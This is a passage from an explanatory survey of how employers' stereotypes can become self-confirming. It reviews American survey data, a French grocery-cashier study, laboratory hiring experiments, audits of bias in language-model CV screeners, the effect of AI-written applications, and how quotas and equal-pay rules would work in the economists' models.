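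Wage comparisons also leave out people without work. Lang and Lehmann cite later work by Johnson and Neal in which Black men earned about 27% less per year than white men of the same age with the same score, mainly because they worked fewer hours. Equally skilled people therefore have quite different outcomes, consistent with the first prediction. But the employment gap shrinks with education. Black high school dropouts worked only 80% as many weeks as white dropouts among men, while Black and white male college graduates worked about the same number. By this measure, Black men gain more from education than white men do, which is the opposite of the second prediction.

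The timing of changes in skill is another problem for the theory. Lang and Lehmann report that Black men's earnings rose sharply relative to white men's from the late 1960s to the mid-to-late 1970s. If families respond to better prospects, the skills of children growing up in those years should have kept catching up. But Derek Neal found in 2006 that the skills of young Black and white men stopped converging, and may have begun to diverge, among those born after 1960. This is weak evidence against the theory, because relative earnings rose partly because Black men who left the labour force were no longer counted in the earnings figures. Schools and neighbourhoods also affect skills. Lang and Lehmann could not rule out that expectations explain the whole skill gap, but thought it unlikely.

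### More schooling, not less

Black Americans in the same survey had about three quarters of a year less schooling than white Americans on average. But when Lang and Manove compared people of the same age with the same test score, Black men had about 1.2 years more schooling than white men, and Black women about 1.3 years more than white women. Neal and Johnson had already found that Black students completed about half a year more schooling after the test than white students with the same score, and that each additional year raised Black students' pay by more.

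One possible explanation is that Black students attended worse schools and needed more years to reach the same score. To check this, Lang and Manove looked at people born after 1961, only about 5% of whom had finished their schooling when they took the test. They accounted for the grade each person had already completed, and in separate comparisons added measures of school quality such as teachers' qualifications, dropout rates and attendance. Black students still went on to get more schooling than white students with the same score.

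In their explanation, Lang and Manove assume, as some older theories do, that employers find it harder to judge Black applicants. They also assume that this difficulty disappears at high levels of education. Employers then rely more on education when they assess Black applicants, who respond by getting more of it. Lundberg and Startz's model predicts less training instead, because employers in it can't see training directly the way they can see a diploma.

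The same poor screening could therefore lead people to acquire more credentials but fewer of the skills that employers can't see. A researcher who measured only years of schooling would miss the drop in skills.

Lang and Manove's model also fits the wage data poorly. If Black workers have more education than white workers with the same score, they should earn more, but they earn the same or somewhat less. When Lang and Manove compared people with the same score and education, a substantial wage gap reappeared. They could not tell whether the gap came from discrimination or from something missing from the data.

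Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious applications and found that a better CV helped applicants with white-sounding names more than those with Black-sounding names. This is some evidence that Black workers have a weaker incentive to train. But they measured only the reward for a better CV, not whether anyone trained less because the reward was smaller.

Overall, the American data count against the idea that expected discrimination leads Black students to leave school early. They are weaker evidence about skills formed in childhood, because the test scores already include any effect that expectations had by then. Lang and Lehmann concluded in 2011 that models of self-confirming stereotypes still had "little empirical content". Such models are hard to test, partly because a model with several equilibria is compatible with many different outcomes.

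### Cashiers and their managers

Employers' beliefs can also affect how well people work after they are hired. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) studied 204 new cashiers in 34 shops of a French grocery chain. Their names suggested that 28% were of North African or sub-Saharan African origin. The cashiers worked with different managers on different days and had no say in their schedules, which a computer program set to match expected demand and the preferences of more senior staff.

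The researchers measured managers' bias with an implicit association test. Managers sorted names and adjectives to the left or right of a screen as quickly as they could. In one round, North African names went on the same side as adjectives such as "incompetent", and in another, French names did. Managers who were faster in the first of these rounds than in the second got a higher bias score. About two thirds of the managers showed moderate to severe bias against North African names.

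Glover and colleagues compared each cashier's work on days with more biased managers to the same cashier's work on days with less biased ones. Biased managers might also be worse at their jobs in general, so the researchers subtracted the corresponding change among majority cashiers. The table shows the effect on minority cashiers of a manager whose bias score was one standard deviation higher.

| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Effect on minority cashiers |
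|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of shifts | 1 percentage point more |
| Time at work | Almost exactly as scheduled | 3.3 minutes less per shift |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | 0.28 fewer |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | 1.2 seconds more |

The effect on absence is more than half of the average absence rate, while the effect on scanning speed is only about 1.5%. The true effects may be larger, because people often get quite different scores when they take this kind of bias test twice. The researchers calculate that this could make their estimates too small by a factor of about 1.8.

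A lack of skill can't explain these differences, because the same cashiers did better on other days. In a later survey, minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse tasks, and they said that these managers were less likely to give them cleaning work. But minority cashiers were less likely to remember biased managers, and cashiers overall worked better under managers they later remembered. Glover and colleagues therefore think that biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers, who then put in less effort.

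Managers may have caused some of the lost working time. Cashiers could leave when their shift ended, but managers could ask them to stay, and most of the lost time came from minority cashiers staying late less often. Absences are better evidence that the cashiers themselves chose to work less, because they knew weeks in advance which managers they would be working with.

Only half of the former cashiers answered the study's survey. Managers took the bias test an average of 17 months after the period studied, so earlier bad experiences with minority staff could have contributed to their scores, although the researchers consider this unlikely. The researchers also can't rule out that biased managers made minority cashiers more conscious of a stereotype, which can lower performance even if nobody intends it.

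Across all shifts, minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well, but with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served an estimated 9% more customers. Glover and colleagues suggest that the firm had set a higher hiring standard for minority applicants because minority cashiers performed worse under biased managers. In that case, the firm would seem to have treated both groups fairly, judging by average performance. A hiring model fitted to the average performance figures would also rate the groups as equal, because it could not separate the cashiers' ability from the effect of their managers.

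More than three absences could lead to a cashier's dismissal, and only 30% to 40% of the new cashiers were offered a longer contract. The researchers had no data on who got one, so they could not tell whether the loop extended to contract decisions. The cashiers were also responding to how managers treated them at work, so the study doesn't show that people train less because they expect to be turned down.

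### Laboratory markets with identical groups

Laboratory experiments can test that response directly. The researcher randomly assigns people to be employers, green workers or purple workers, so the two groups of workers are alike on average at the start. Workers can "train" by paying money to become more valuable to an employer.

In *Discrimination*, Anderson, Fryer and Holt (2005) describe an early experiment by Roland Fryer, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt that tested Coate and Loury's model. In one version, training cost purple workers more than green workers for the first ten rounds and the same amount after that. Nobody told the participants about the difference in cost.

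Results varied between sessions. In one session, purple workers began training much more often as soon as their costs fell, but employers took about ten rounds to start hiring more of them, because they could find out whether a worker had trained only by hiring that worker. Green workers stayed ahead in training and hiring. In another session, purple workers overtook green workers and stayed ahead. After ten rounds of high costs, the new costs seemed low to them, while green workers had become used to even lower ones. The same reversal happened in a classroom version. Vecon Lab's *Statistical Discrimination*, a University of Virginia web page for running the game, notes that outcomes with no colour effect are also common in classes.

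As noted earlier, *Discrimination in the Labor Market* found that competition for the same job leads employers to discriminate. Its experiment had 12 separate markets, each with four employers, four green workers and four purple workers, with no initial difference in costs between the two colours. In half the markets, each employer met one worker per round. In the other half, each met one worker of each colour and could hire only one. Three quarters of workers who trained got a high test result, compared with a quarter of those who didn't.

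The researchers compared how often employers hired workers of each colour after a high test result. They always counted whichever colour did better as the favoured one, so chance alone would produce some gap. Without competition, the gap was only 3.1 percentage points. With competition, it was 25.8 points over all 50 rounds and 31.6 points over the last 25. In each of the six competitive markets, employers came to favour one colour consistently. In four of them, it was the colour that had trained slightly more at the start.

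Competition has this effect because an employer who must choose between two workers has a reason to favour the colour that seems slightly better, even if the difference might not matter when the employer can hire both. In the last 25 rounds, when both workers had high results, the favoured worker was 50 percentage points more likely to get the job.

The simplest theory predicts that workers of the disfavoured colour will stop training altogether, but they kept training at a fairly high rate. About 42% of employers did not consistently favour either colour, and most of the others used colour only to break ties, so a disfavoured worker with a high result could still get the job if the rival had a low one. Employers in this experiment therefore produced a large gap in hiring but only a modest gap in training.

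### Groups with a history of inequality

In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) deliberately created a gap between groups of workers and then removed its original cause. Their experiment had 268 participants in 15 sessions. Each worker decided whether to train while an employer decided whether to hire. Unlike in Coate and Loury's model, there was no test, so the employer saw only the worker's colour. With low training costs, it was worthwhile to train if the chance of being hired was at least two thirds, and to hire if the chance that the worker had trained was at least two thirds. All participants could see how often workers of each colour had trained and been hired up to that point.

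For the first ten rounds, training cost purple workers so much that it was never worthwhile. For the next ten, it cost them the same as other workers. Employers then received a subsidy for hiring purple workers, which was later removed. The table shows the five sessions in which the subsidy was small and lasted ten rounds.

| Stage | Green workers who trained | Purple workers who trained | Green workers hired | Purple workers hired |
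|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training costs purple workers more | 90% | 7% | 91% | 14% |
| Equal costs | 86% | 50% | 89% | 52% |
| Subsidy for hiring purple workers | 76% | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Subsidy removed | 80% | 48% | 72% | 42% |

In almost all of the 15 sessions, a gap in hiring persisted after costs became equal. But it was smaller than when costs were unequal, and only 12% of purple workers never trained in that stage. A history of unequal costs was enough to keep hiring unequal between identical groups for at least ten rounds, but it did not produce the complete separation that the theory allows.

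While the subsidy lasted, purple workers trained about as often as green workers. The gap returned when it ended, even in sessions where the subsidy had been so large that employers gained from hiring any purple worker, trained or not. Employers' reported estimates of how likely each worker was to have trained had barely changed. Most employers had hired purple workers for the subsidy and had not become confident enough to hire them without it. A 20-round subsidy had a more lasting effect. After it ended, 67% of purple workers trained and employers hired 63%, compared with 80% and 71% of green workers.

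Quotas had a different effect in an experiment by Nick Feltovich, Lata Gangadharan and Michael Kidd, which Dianat and colleagues summarise. Workers trained significantly more after the quota ended than while it was in force. The experiment included a test, as in Coate and Loury's model, and workers who know they will be hired have little reason to train to pass it. In Dianat and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, workers gained most from training when they were certain to be hired. Whether a promise of jobs encourages training thus depends on whether workers still have to show that they are qualified.

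Workers do not always respond as strongly as the theory predicts, or even in the predicted direction. In an earlier experiment by Kidd, Paul Carlin and Jonathan Pot, a computer made the employers' decisions, and workers trained more than the theory predicted.

Employers can also come to favour a larger group without any response from workers. Anderson and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment by Douglas Davis in which participants saw values drawn from two identical populations, with about 80% of the draws coming from one of them. When participants could then choose, they took about 60% of their draws from the population they had seen more often. The share rose to about 70% if they had a list of the highest value from each population in each earlier round. The larger sample usually contained the best single result, which made that population look better.

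### Which response has the best support

The laboratory results show that people can respond to their chances of being hired by changing how much they train. But these experiments made the response unusually easy. Participants could train with a single choice, they saw the results within minutes, and in the main experiments they could see how each colour had fared. Real applicants must often decide years in advance, with much less information about their odds. The American survey suggests that Black students, if anything, responded by getting more schooling.

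The best evidence from a real workplace is about effort on the job, because the French study observed the same people under different managers. The study also shows that a supervisor's bias can lower performance without changing anyone's skills. None of these studies measured whether people stop applying after repeated rejections, or whether borrowers become less likely to repay after a lender refuses them or charges them more.

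The cashiers' performance seems to have depended on contact with a manager, which hiring software that only screens applications does not provide. Such software could lower a group's skills only through decisions about training, and the evidence for that response is much weaker outside the laboratory.

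## 2023 to 2026: language models as screeners, and where the comparison fails

In Coate and Loury's model, employers base each group's hiring standard on the group's record, and applicants know that standard when they decide whether to train. Either assumption may fail for screening software, so anyone applying the theory to a real system has to check each one separately.

### What the software learns from

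An employer can now give a general-purpose language model a CV and a job description and ask for a rating. The developer trained the model on text from many sources, not on how this employer's hires turned out. Rating CVs does not change the model, so earlier results affect later ratings only if someone puts them into the prompt, as in Wu and colleagues' hiring game. The developer will eventually release a new version, but usually without knowing how the employer's hires performed.

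Specialist vendors describe other designs. PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* says its match score is calculated from the skills on a CV by a fixed formula, not a predictive model, so there is nothing to refit. Workday says its HiredScore software learns from positive and negative examples of "considered candidates", in the same proportion for each group. It also leaves out university names, hobbies and location, which could reveal a candidate's group. HireVue says it penalises differences between groups' scores while training its scoring models, and tests each model for adverse impact before deployment.

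Balancing the examples could weaken the economists' loop, because a group's poor record would no longer raise the standard its members have to meet. In the example market, if half of each group's examples were positive, a model that treated those shares as accurate would set a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, and 60% of each group would train. But an outsider can't tell from a balanced set of examples how often the vendor refits the model, or whether the new examples are people the old model recommended.

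A hiring platform in Mexico does learn from what happens to workers after they are hired. *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) studies three of its large clients, which hire for jobs such as warehouse and shop work. New employees answer 42 questions about traits such as diligence and emotional control, and the platform records whether they are still there after 90 days. It then fits a separate model for each firm to predict which applicants will stay. The models do not use sex, age or education.

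The first model learned from workers who joined before the software screened anyone, so its own selections did not shape its data. Later hires have been screened by the software, and refitting the model to them would mean learning from workers it had helped select. It is unclear whether the platform does this. The link between screening and workers' decisions to acquire skills is also weak here, because the questions are about attitudes and the outcome is staying in the job. Neither is the kind of skill that workers acquire in Coate and Loury's model.

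The Mexican firms' models also differ from one another. Alidaee and colleagues built their own versions from the platform's data, and each firm's model ranked a worker who stayed above one who left at least 85% of the time. Yet different firms' models ranked the same applicants in almost unrelated ways, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.11. Someone who scores badly at one of these firms therefore has a second chance at another, unlike an applicant in a monoculture.

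On the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com, hiring outcomes feed back into screening more fully. The site ranks the bids for each job using a reputation score based on the bidder's past reviews (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025, *Signaling in the Age of AI*). Employers review the people they hire, and those reviews affect later rankings. The average job in the paper's data attracts about 51 bids, so a newcomer far down the list may never get a first review. This feedback depends on each worker's own record rather than a belief about a group, but a group that starts with fewer reviews will also start further down the list.

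### A bias that no data confirm

Unlike a self-confirming belief, a language model's bias can last for years even if new data contradict it, as long as nobody refits the model on those data. In this respect, the bias is more like the dislike in Becker's theory than like a belief.

Suppose a fixed model in effect requires a score of 0.75 from one group in the example market. The gain from training is then 0.375, so only 20% of the group train, as at the low point in Coate and Loury's model. If the employer switches to a model that requires 0.6 from everyone, the gain rises to 0.48 and 60% of the next cohort train. An employer who set the standard from the group's record would have required 0.8 and kept the group at 20%.

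A gap caused by a fixed model therefore lasts only as long as the model is in use, provided that nobody else learns from the results. If managers notice that few members of the group are qualified and raise their own standards, the gap can continue after the model is withdrawn.

### Which groups language models favour

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 language models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. They generated CVs from public data on what each occupation requires and added a short statement of the candidate's sex, race and disability status. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times. They varied qualifications and group independently to estimate how much weight the models gave to each.

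Nine of the models were trained only on large amounts of text. The other 20 also had alignment training, which adapts a model to human instructions and norms. The table compares these 20 with human employers in 169 earlier experiments that used fictitious applications.

| Otherwise similar candidates | Aligned language models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 13% more often selected | 4% more positive replies |
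| Black compared with white | 9% more often selected | 32% fewer positive replies |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled | 6% less often selected | 41% fewer positive replies |

When two candidates are otherwise identical, a 13% advantage means the woman gets the job about 53 times out of 100. Every aligned model favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates, while the results for disability varied more. The comparison with humans is loose because the models always chose between two people whose groups were stated outright.

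Wang and colleagues also compared ten pairs of models before and after alignment training. After training, the advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large, and the disability penalty was about two and a half times as large. But the models had barely responded to qualifications before training, and the weight they gave qualifications also grew, by a factor of 3.4 to 4.5. Relative to that weight, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by 10% to 53%, while the disability penalty shrank by at least a quarter. Much of the amplification thus reflects a change from near-random choices to consistent ones.

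To look for a cause, the researchers examined the safety-related part of the alignment data for Olmo 3, the only model family in the study with fully public training data. Material supporting disabled people's equal standing was 34% less common than equivalent material about gender and 40% less common than equivalent material about race. This fits the pattern, but a proper test would require retraining the model with more of this supportive material about disability.

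One result resembles statistical discrimination. When a CV showed no work experience, the aligned models marked down women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more than other candidates. Wang and colleagues could not say whether the models' inferences about these groups were accurate.

Results vary across other audits. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave six mid-sized models 332,044 real job adverts from an Indian government portal and asked whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", who were equally qualified. Most models favoured men, but the share of women chosen ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. Even after the researchers adjusted each model to choose women half the time, most models picked women for lower-paid jobs than men, with a pay gap ranging from about 9% for Llama 3.1 to 57% for Ministral. Llama 3 picked women for better-paid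 jobs.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 appears in both studies. It favoured women when it compared two detailed CVs, but chose them only 41% of the time when it was given just the advert and a title. So the direction of the bias can depend on the task as well as the model.

The bias of older models also depended on the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested systems such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. On average, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, yet most recommended lower pay for women.

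Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, found almost no average effect of sex or ethnicity when Gemini 2.0 Flash rated fictional freelancers for software projects. Names that sounded female or Arabic changed the score by 0.002 points or less on a ten-point scale. Having no track record on the platform lowered the score by 1.2 points, and one completed project halved that penalty. Even a model that ignores names could therefore disadvantage people whom clients had already passed over, because they have shorter records.

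In the audits, language models reproduced some old inequalities but not others. Compared with experiments on employers, the 29-model study found a racial advantage in the opposite direction and a much smaller disability penalty. But the Indian study found the familiar sorting of men and women into different occupations, and Bone and colleagues found that further training made models less likely to choose older applicants. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, so these figures are a poor guide to any system an employer buys today.

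A bias as small as the average disability penalty would probably not start the economists' loop. Suppose it lowered the hiring rate of a group at the high point of the example market by 6%, which corresponds to raising the threshold from 0.4 to about 0.44. The gain from training would rise slightly, from 0.48 to 0.49, because the threshold would be closer to the middle. The group would lose jobs directly, but its members would have no reason to train less.

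### Who gets to see the job

In CV scoring, as in Coate and Loury's model, the screener judges whoever turns up. Advertising and sourcing are closer to Mailath and colleagues' search model, because they determine whom the employer meets. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) distinguishes finding candidates for a recruiter from judging whether they are qualified, and describes newer AI agents that carry out headhunting tasks themselves. Such an agent could search mainly in one group, as the firms in the search model do.

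There is less evidence on who sees job adverts than on CV scoring, and it is older. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi cite a 2019 study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, which found that Facebook adverts for careers in science and technology disproportionately reached men, although the wording was neutral. They also cite a 2024 study by Zhang and Kuhn, which found gender bias in the job recommendations of Chinese job boards. Neither study shows whether the people who missed out later trained less.

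An advertising system can leave out a group without estimating its members' skills. Suppose an employer has $1,000 to spend, and it costs 1 cent to show an advert to a man and 1.2 cents to show it to a woman. Men and women who see the advert are equally likely to click. Spending everything on men buys 100,000 views, compared with about 91,700 if the employer splits the money evenly. A system that maximises clicks will therefore show the advert only to men. As in the search model, effort used on one group is unavailable for the other, and a small difference between the groups can redirect all of it.

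The resemblance is limited because firms in the search model are right that skilled reds are scarce, whereas an advertising system that responds to prices or clicks may pass over a group with many skilled members.

But the shortage can become real if the group responds by training less. Suppose people in the example market can apply for a job only if they see an advert for it, and the adverts reach a share e of a group at the high point. The gain from training is then 0.48e, which falls below 0.4 when e is less than about 83%. If the adverts reach 80% of the group, the gain is 0.384 and the qualified share drops to 20%. The employer's CV screening may have been fair until then, but if the employer refits the standard to the group's new record, it will require a score of 0.8.

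Zhao and Wei point out that data on clicks and applications don't separate exposure, preference and qualification. Someone who never saw an advert looks the same in the records as someone who wasn't interested, so a system that learns from clicks may show even fewer adverts to a group that already saw few.

### When applicants use AI too

Applicants can use language models to write their applications, which makes it harder for employers to tell who is skilled. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models were widely available, making an application one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker as much as lowering their price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After workers began using language models, employers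 valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted completion.

Cui and colleagues found a similar change when the platform introduced its own tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. In a survey reported in *Four Years of GenAI* (2026), only 27% of hiring professionals were confident that their methods could identify genuine skill.

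The example market shows what this could do to training. Suppose AI makes some applicants' scores meaningless, so that they are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 whether or not the person trained. If this happens to a share m of applicants, and employers know the share but not which scores are affected, the gain from training at a threshold s becomes

gain = (1 − m) × 2s(1 − s)

Employers also change the threshold. They trust the score less and rely more on what they expect of the group:

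s = (1 − π) + m(1 − 2π) / (2(1 − m))

| Share of scores that are meaningless | None | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed if employers expect 60% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Gain from training | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Share who train | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Score needed if employers expect 20% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Gain from training | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.135 |
| Share who train | 20% | 20% | 20% |

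When 10% of scores are meaningless, both groups stay where they were, but the standards for them move further apart. The tipping point also rises from 0.276 to 0.35, so a group that employers expected to be 30% qualified now falls to 20% instead of climbing to 60%. When more than a fifth of scores are meaningless, the gain stays below 0.4 at every threshold. The gap between the groups then closes, but only because the better-placed group also stops training.

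AI doesn't always make applications less informative. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT. Overall, access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors about the writers' expertise by 4% to 9%. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators judged their expertise more accurately. In the example market, this would be like making the test more informative for one group, which would raise its members' gain from training.

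*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that language models used as screeners consistently preferred some models' writing to others', whatever the candidate's quality, and tended to prefer their own. Applicants could then improve their chances by switching AI writing tools instead of acquiring skills.

Employers who stop trusting written applications have to rely on something else. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between employers' replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%, and they note that this may favour established workers over newcomers. Reputation may also be a poor substitute for written applications. Galdin and Silbert estimated that workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in their ability. In their simulation of a market where written applications carry no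 information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, show that a shift to credentials can be the best response even for an employer using the most sophisticated screening rule possible. In their model, employers see credentials and work history but have to infer other qualities from material that applicants can embellish, some much more easily than others. As those differences grow, the best rule approaches ignoring the material and hiring on credentials and work history alone. The proof assumes that, among people with the same credentials, the ability to embellish is unrelated to the ability to do the job.

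Evaluating applicants also takes time and money. Qian and Yu describe a model by Ashlagi and colleagues (2026) in which a firm must pay to evaluate candidates properly. As AI makes application materials less informative, the firm gives more weight to experience and may reject inexperienced people who would have done well. A cheap intermediate assessment can give them another chance. *Better Together* (2025) provides some evidence that such assessments are useful. It suggests that reports from AI interviews may be especially informative for junior technical jobs, where CVs reveal little.

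The shift to experience matters more for the economists' loop than the noise does. Experience is partly a record of whom employers hired before. If employers rely on it more heavily, a group that was once excluded can stay behind even if its members are just as able as other applicants and employers hold no beliefs about the group.

AI's effect on workers' training depends on which skills employers can still observe. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model tests that reward both routine work, which AI makes easy for everyone, and creative work, which depends on expertise. If AI becomes good enough at the routine part, everyone relies on it and the results no longer separate experts from others. Tests with a large enough creative part still reward expertise, but only while AI cannot also do that part. The paper's data come from programming contests held before ChatGPT,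 so they support the distinction between the two kinds of work but do not test whether AI makes results stop identifying experts.

### Comparing the links

Applicants can respond to a standard only if they have some idea of what it is. HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) describes how and why the company uses AI in its assessments, and HireVue says the document is partly for candidates who want to know what its algorithms look for. But the US privacy group EPIC says on *Consumer Cases*, a page about its complaints, that HireVue did not give candidates their scores or the logic behind them. Even a clear general explanation would not tell applicants how often the software accepts trained and untrained people like them, and people who never see an advert have even less information.

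The table compares three kinds of system with the loop in the theory.

| Link | General language model rating CVs | Model fitted to hiring or employment records | Advert delivery and sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It treats groups differently | Holds, but the direction varies | Partly holds: the pymetrics records show gaps at some positions | Partly holds: older studies found gaps between men and women |
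| A group's past results affect its treatment | Fails in ordinary use | Partly holds: depends on the data and any balancing | Partly holds: past clicks can matter |
| The system learns from the results of its own choices | Fails in ordinary use | Holds for Freelancer.com's ranking; untested for the hiring vendors | Partly holds: systems that learn from clicks see only the people they reached |
| It decides whom the employer looks for | Fails | Fails when it only judges applicants | Holds |
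| People know how it treats their group | Untested | Partly holds: some vendors give general explanations | Fails for people who never see the advert |
| People train less because of it | Untested | Untested | Untested |

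## 1993 to 2026: ways to break a lock-in

A remedy can remove an unequal equilibrium, so that the groups stay equal after the remedy ends, or it can improve outcomes only while it lasts. Supporters of affirmative action in the United States have usually hoped it would be temporary. Fang and Moro recall that in 1978 Justice Harry Blackmun of the Supreme Court hoped it would be unnecessary "within a decade at most". In 2003, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor expected it to be unnecessary in another 25 years. Coate and Loury wrote in 1993 that economists had ignored whether the gains would last after the policy ended.

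### Quotas and the patronising equilibrium

Coate and Loury model affirmative action as a quota that requires employers to give the demanding job to the same share of each group. A software vendor that forces its model to recommend candidates from every group at the same rate imposes a similar constraint.

In the example market, employers hire 64.8% of the group at the high point and 10.4% of the group at the low point. How they close this gap depends on the sizes of the groups. If the low group is a tiny minority, the cheapest way to comply is to leave the majority's threshold at 0.4 and lower the minority's until its hiring rate is also 64.8%. With 20% of the minority qualified, the threshold s must satisfy

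0.2(1 − s²) + 0.8(1 − s)² = 0.648

which gives s = 0.24. A trained member of the minority then has a 94% chance of getting the job, and an untrained member has a 57% chance. The gain from training is 0.37, still below 0.4, so the share who train stays at 20%.

Coate and Loury describe these employers as patronising the group, because they hire its members at the same rate as other applicants while correctly believing that few are qualified. Only 29% of minority hires can do the job, compared with 78% of majority hires, and employers lose 27 for every 100 minority applicants. If the quota ends, the threshold returns to 0.8 and the hiring rate to 10.4%.

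The quota can even stop a minority from rising when it would have risen without the quota. For example, if employers expect 30% of the minority to be qualified, they set its threshold at 0.27 under the quota. The gain is then just under 0.4, and only 20% train.

If the two groups are equal in size, hiring so many unqualified people from the low group would cost employers too much, so they also raise the high group's threshold. The most profitable thresholds are 0.52 for the low group and 0.71 for the high group, and employers then hire 33% of each. The gain from training is 0.50 for the low group and 0.41 for the high group, so 60% of each group trains. Employers now prefer a threshold of 0.4 for everyone, and the quota can end. But for one cohort the high group's hiring rate is half what it was, and employers' average profit per 100 applicants falls from 20 to 11 before rising to 36.

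In this market, the quota works at once if the low group makes up between about 10% and 52% of applicants. If that group makes up more than about 80%, employers comply mainly by becoming stricter with the other group, whose members then stop training. Both groups end up at 20%, so the quota makes them equal without helping anyone.

A less ambitious target can work better. If employers only had to hire the tiny minority at four fifths of the majority's rate, or 51.8%, they would set a threshold of 0.35. The gain would be 0.45, and 60% of the minority would train. Employers would then choose to hire 64.8% of the minority, more than the rule required. Fang and Moro report that in another paper by Coate and Loury, where employers are also prejudiced, gradually rising targets may be more likely to eliminate disparities than a demand for immediate proportional representation.

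A quota can also leave a group less skilled than before. Coate and Loury show this with a test whose result can be pass, unclear or fail. Suppose 40% of trained people pass and 60% get an unclear result, while 30% of untrained people get an unclear result and 70% fail. Training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a bad hire costs an employer twice what a good one brings in. If employers accept unclear results, training is worth 0.7, so 70% of people train. If employers reject them, training is worth 0.4 and 40% train.

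Now suppose that 40% of a small minority and 70% of the majority train. To meet the quota, employers start hiring some minority applicants who failed the test, which makes training less worthwhile for the minority. The share who train falls from 40% to 35%, 32% and 31% in successive rounds, and settles at 30%. Employers now have a lower opinion of the group than they did before the quota, and that opinion is accurate.

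Coate and Loury found that a quota is certain to end the stereotype if a higher threshold always means a lower hiring rate, even after people have adjusted their training. The example market doesn't meet this condition, because thresholds of 0.24 and 0.4 both lead to a hiring rate of 64.8%. To check the condition in a real market, a regulator would have to know how accurate the employers' tests are and how training costs vary, including for people who have never trained.

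*Experimenting with affirmative action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008) tested the model's two possible outcomes in the laboratory. Workers in the experiment trained more than the theory predicted, which would make the patronising outcome harder to reach.

### Quotas in other markets

A quota has no such drawback in Gu and Norman's model, where skills are fixed and the groups differ only in which jobs their qualified members accept. Suppose a smaller share of unemployed women than of unemployed men are qualified. To hire the same share of each, high-tech firms have to set a lower standard for women. A qualified woman then has a better chance of a high-tech job than a qualified man, so she has more reason to turn down low-tech work and stay unemployed. But then unemployed women would be at least as likely as unemployed men to be qualified, which contradicts the assumption, so the quota is consistent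 only with equal treatment.

Easier access to good jobs can't discourage these workers from acquiring a skill they already have. Gu and Norman compare only the steady states before and after the policy, and don't work out how the market would move between them. They also argue that equal treatment is unstable in some markets, so the quota might have to be permanent there to keep the gap from reopening.

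Pay is fixed in both of these models, so a quota at least gets more of the disadvantaged group into better jobs. Fang and Moro describe Moro and Norman's finding that when firms compete over wages, a quota can leave the people it was meant to help worse off. Suppose a qualified worker adds 10 to output in the complex task and anyone adds 3 in the simple task. If the quota makes a firm promote people who have only a 10% chance of being qualified, it will pay them 1, their average output there. Group members who stay in the simple task also get 1 instead of 3, because each one the firm hires obliges it to promote more of the group.

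### Equal pay and equal search

Mailath and colleagues show that when firms discriminate by searching for only one group, equal pay alone can strengthen the pattern. In their model, skilled workers in the other group, the reds, are scarce but accept lower wages. Equal pay removes that incentive to search for them.

The earlier example, in which a tenth of reds train for free, shows roughly how large the effect is. A match with a red was worth 18.2 to a firm and a match with a green 15.6. If firms had to pay reds the same as greens, and greens' pay did not change, both would be worth 15.6, and a firm that searched for both colours instead of only greens would lose 0.98 rather than 0.94. Reds who found a job would earn as much as greens, but reds would still be unemployed more often, and fewer of them would train.

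Mailath and colleagues therefore recommend combining equal pay with rules about how firms search. If every firm has to search for both colours, the unequal equilibrium disappears, because the market has only one equilibrium when firms ignore colour. In that equilibrium, searching for both colours is the most profitable policy, so firms have no reason to return to searching for one. Firms in this model don't need a hiring quota to change their opinions, since they recognise a skilled red worker as soon as they meet one.

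In practice, such rules require firms to advertise jobs widely, or to include members of disadvantaged groups among the people they approach and interview. Mailath and colleagues concede that token efforts are hard to distinguish from sincere ones. Greens and firms may also resist the rules, since both can lose when firms stop excluding reds.

The alternative is to help reds search, for instance with coaching in how to look for work or better information about vacancies. In the invented case where no reds train, reds would have to find vacant firms about 2.7 times as fast before the first to train would gain from it.

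### Paying for training

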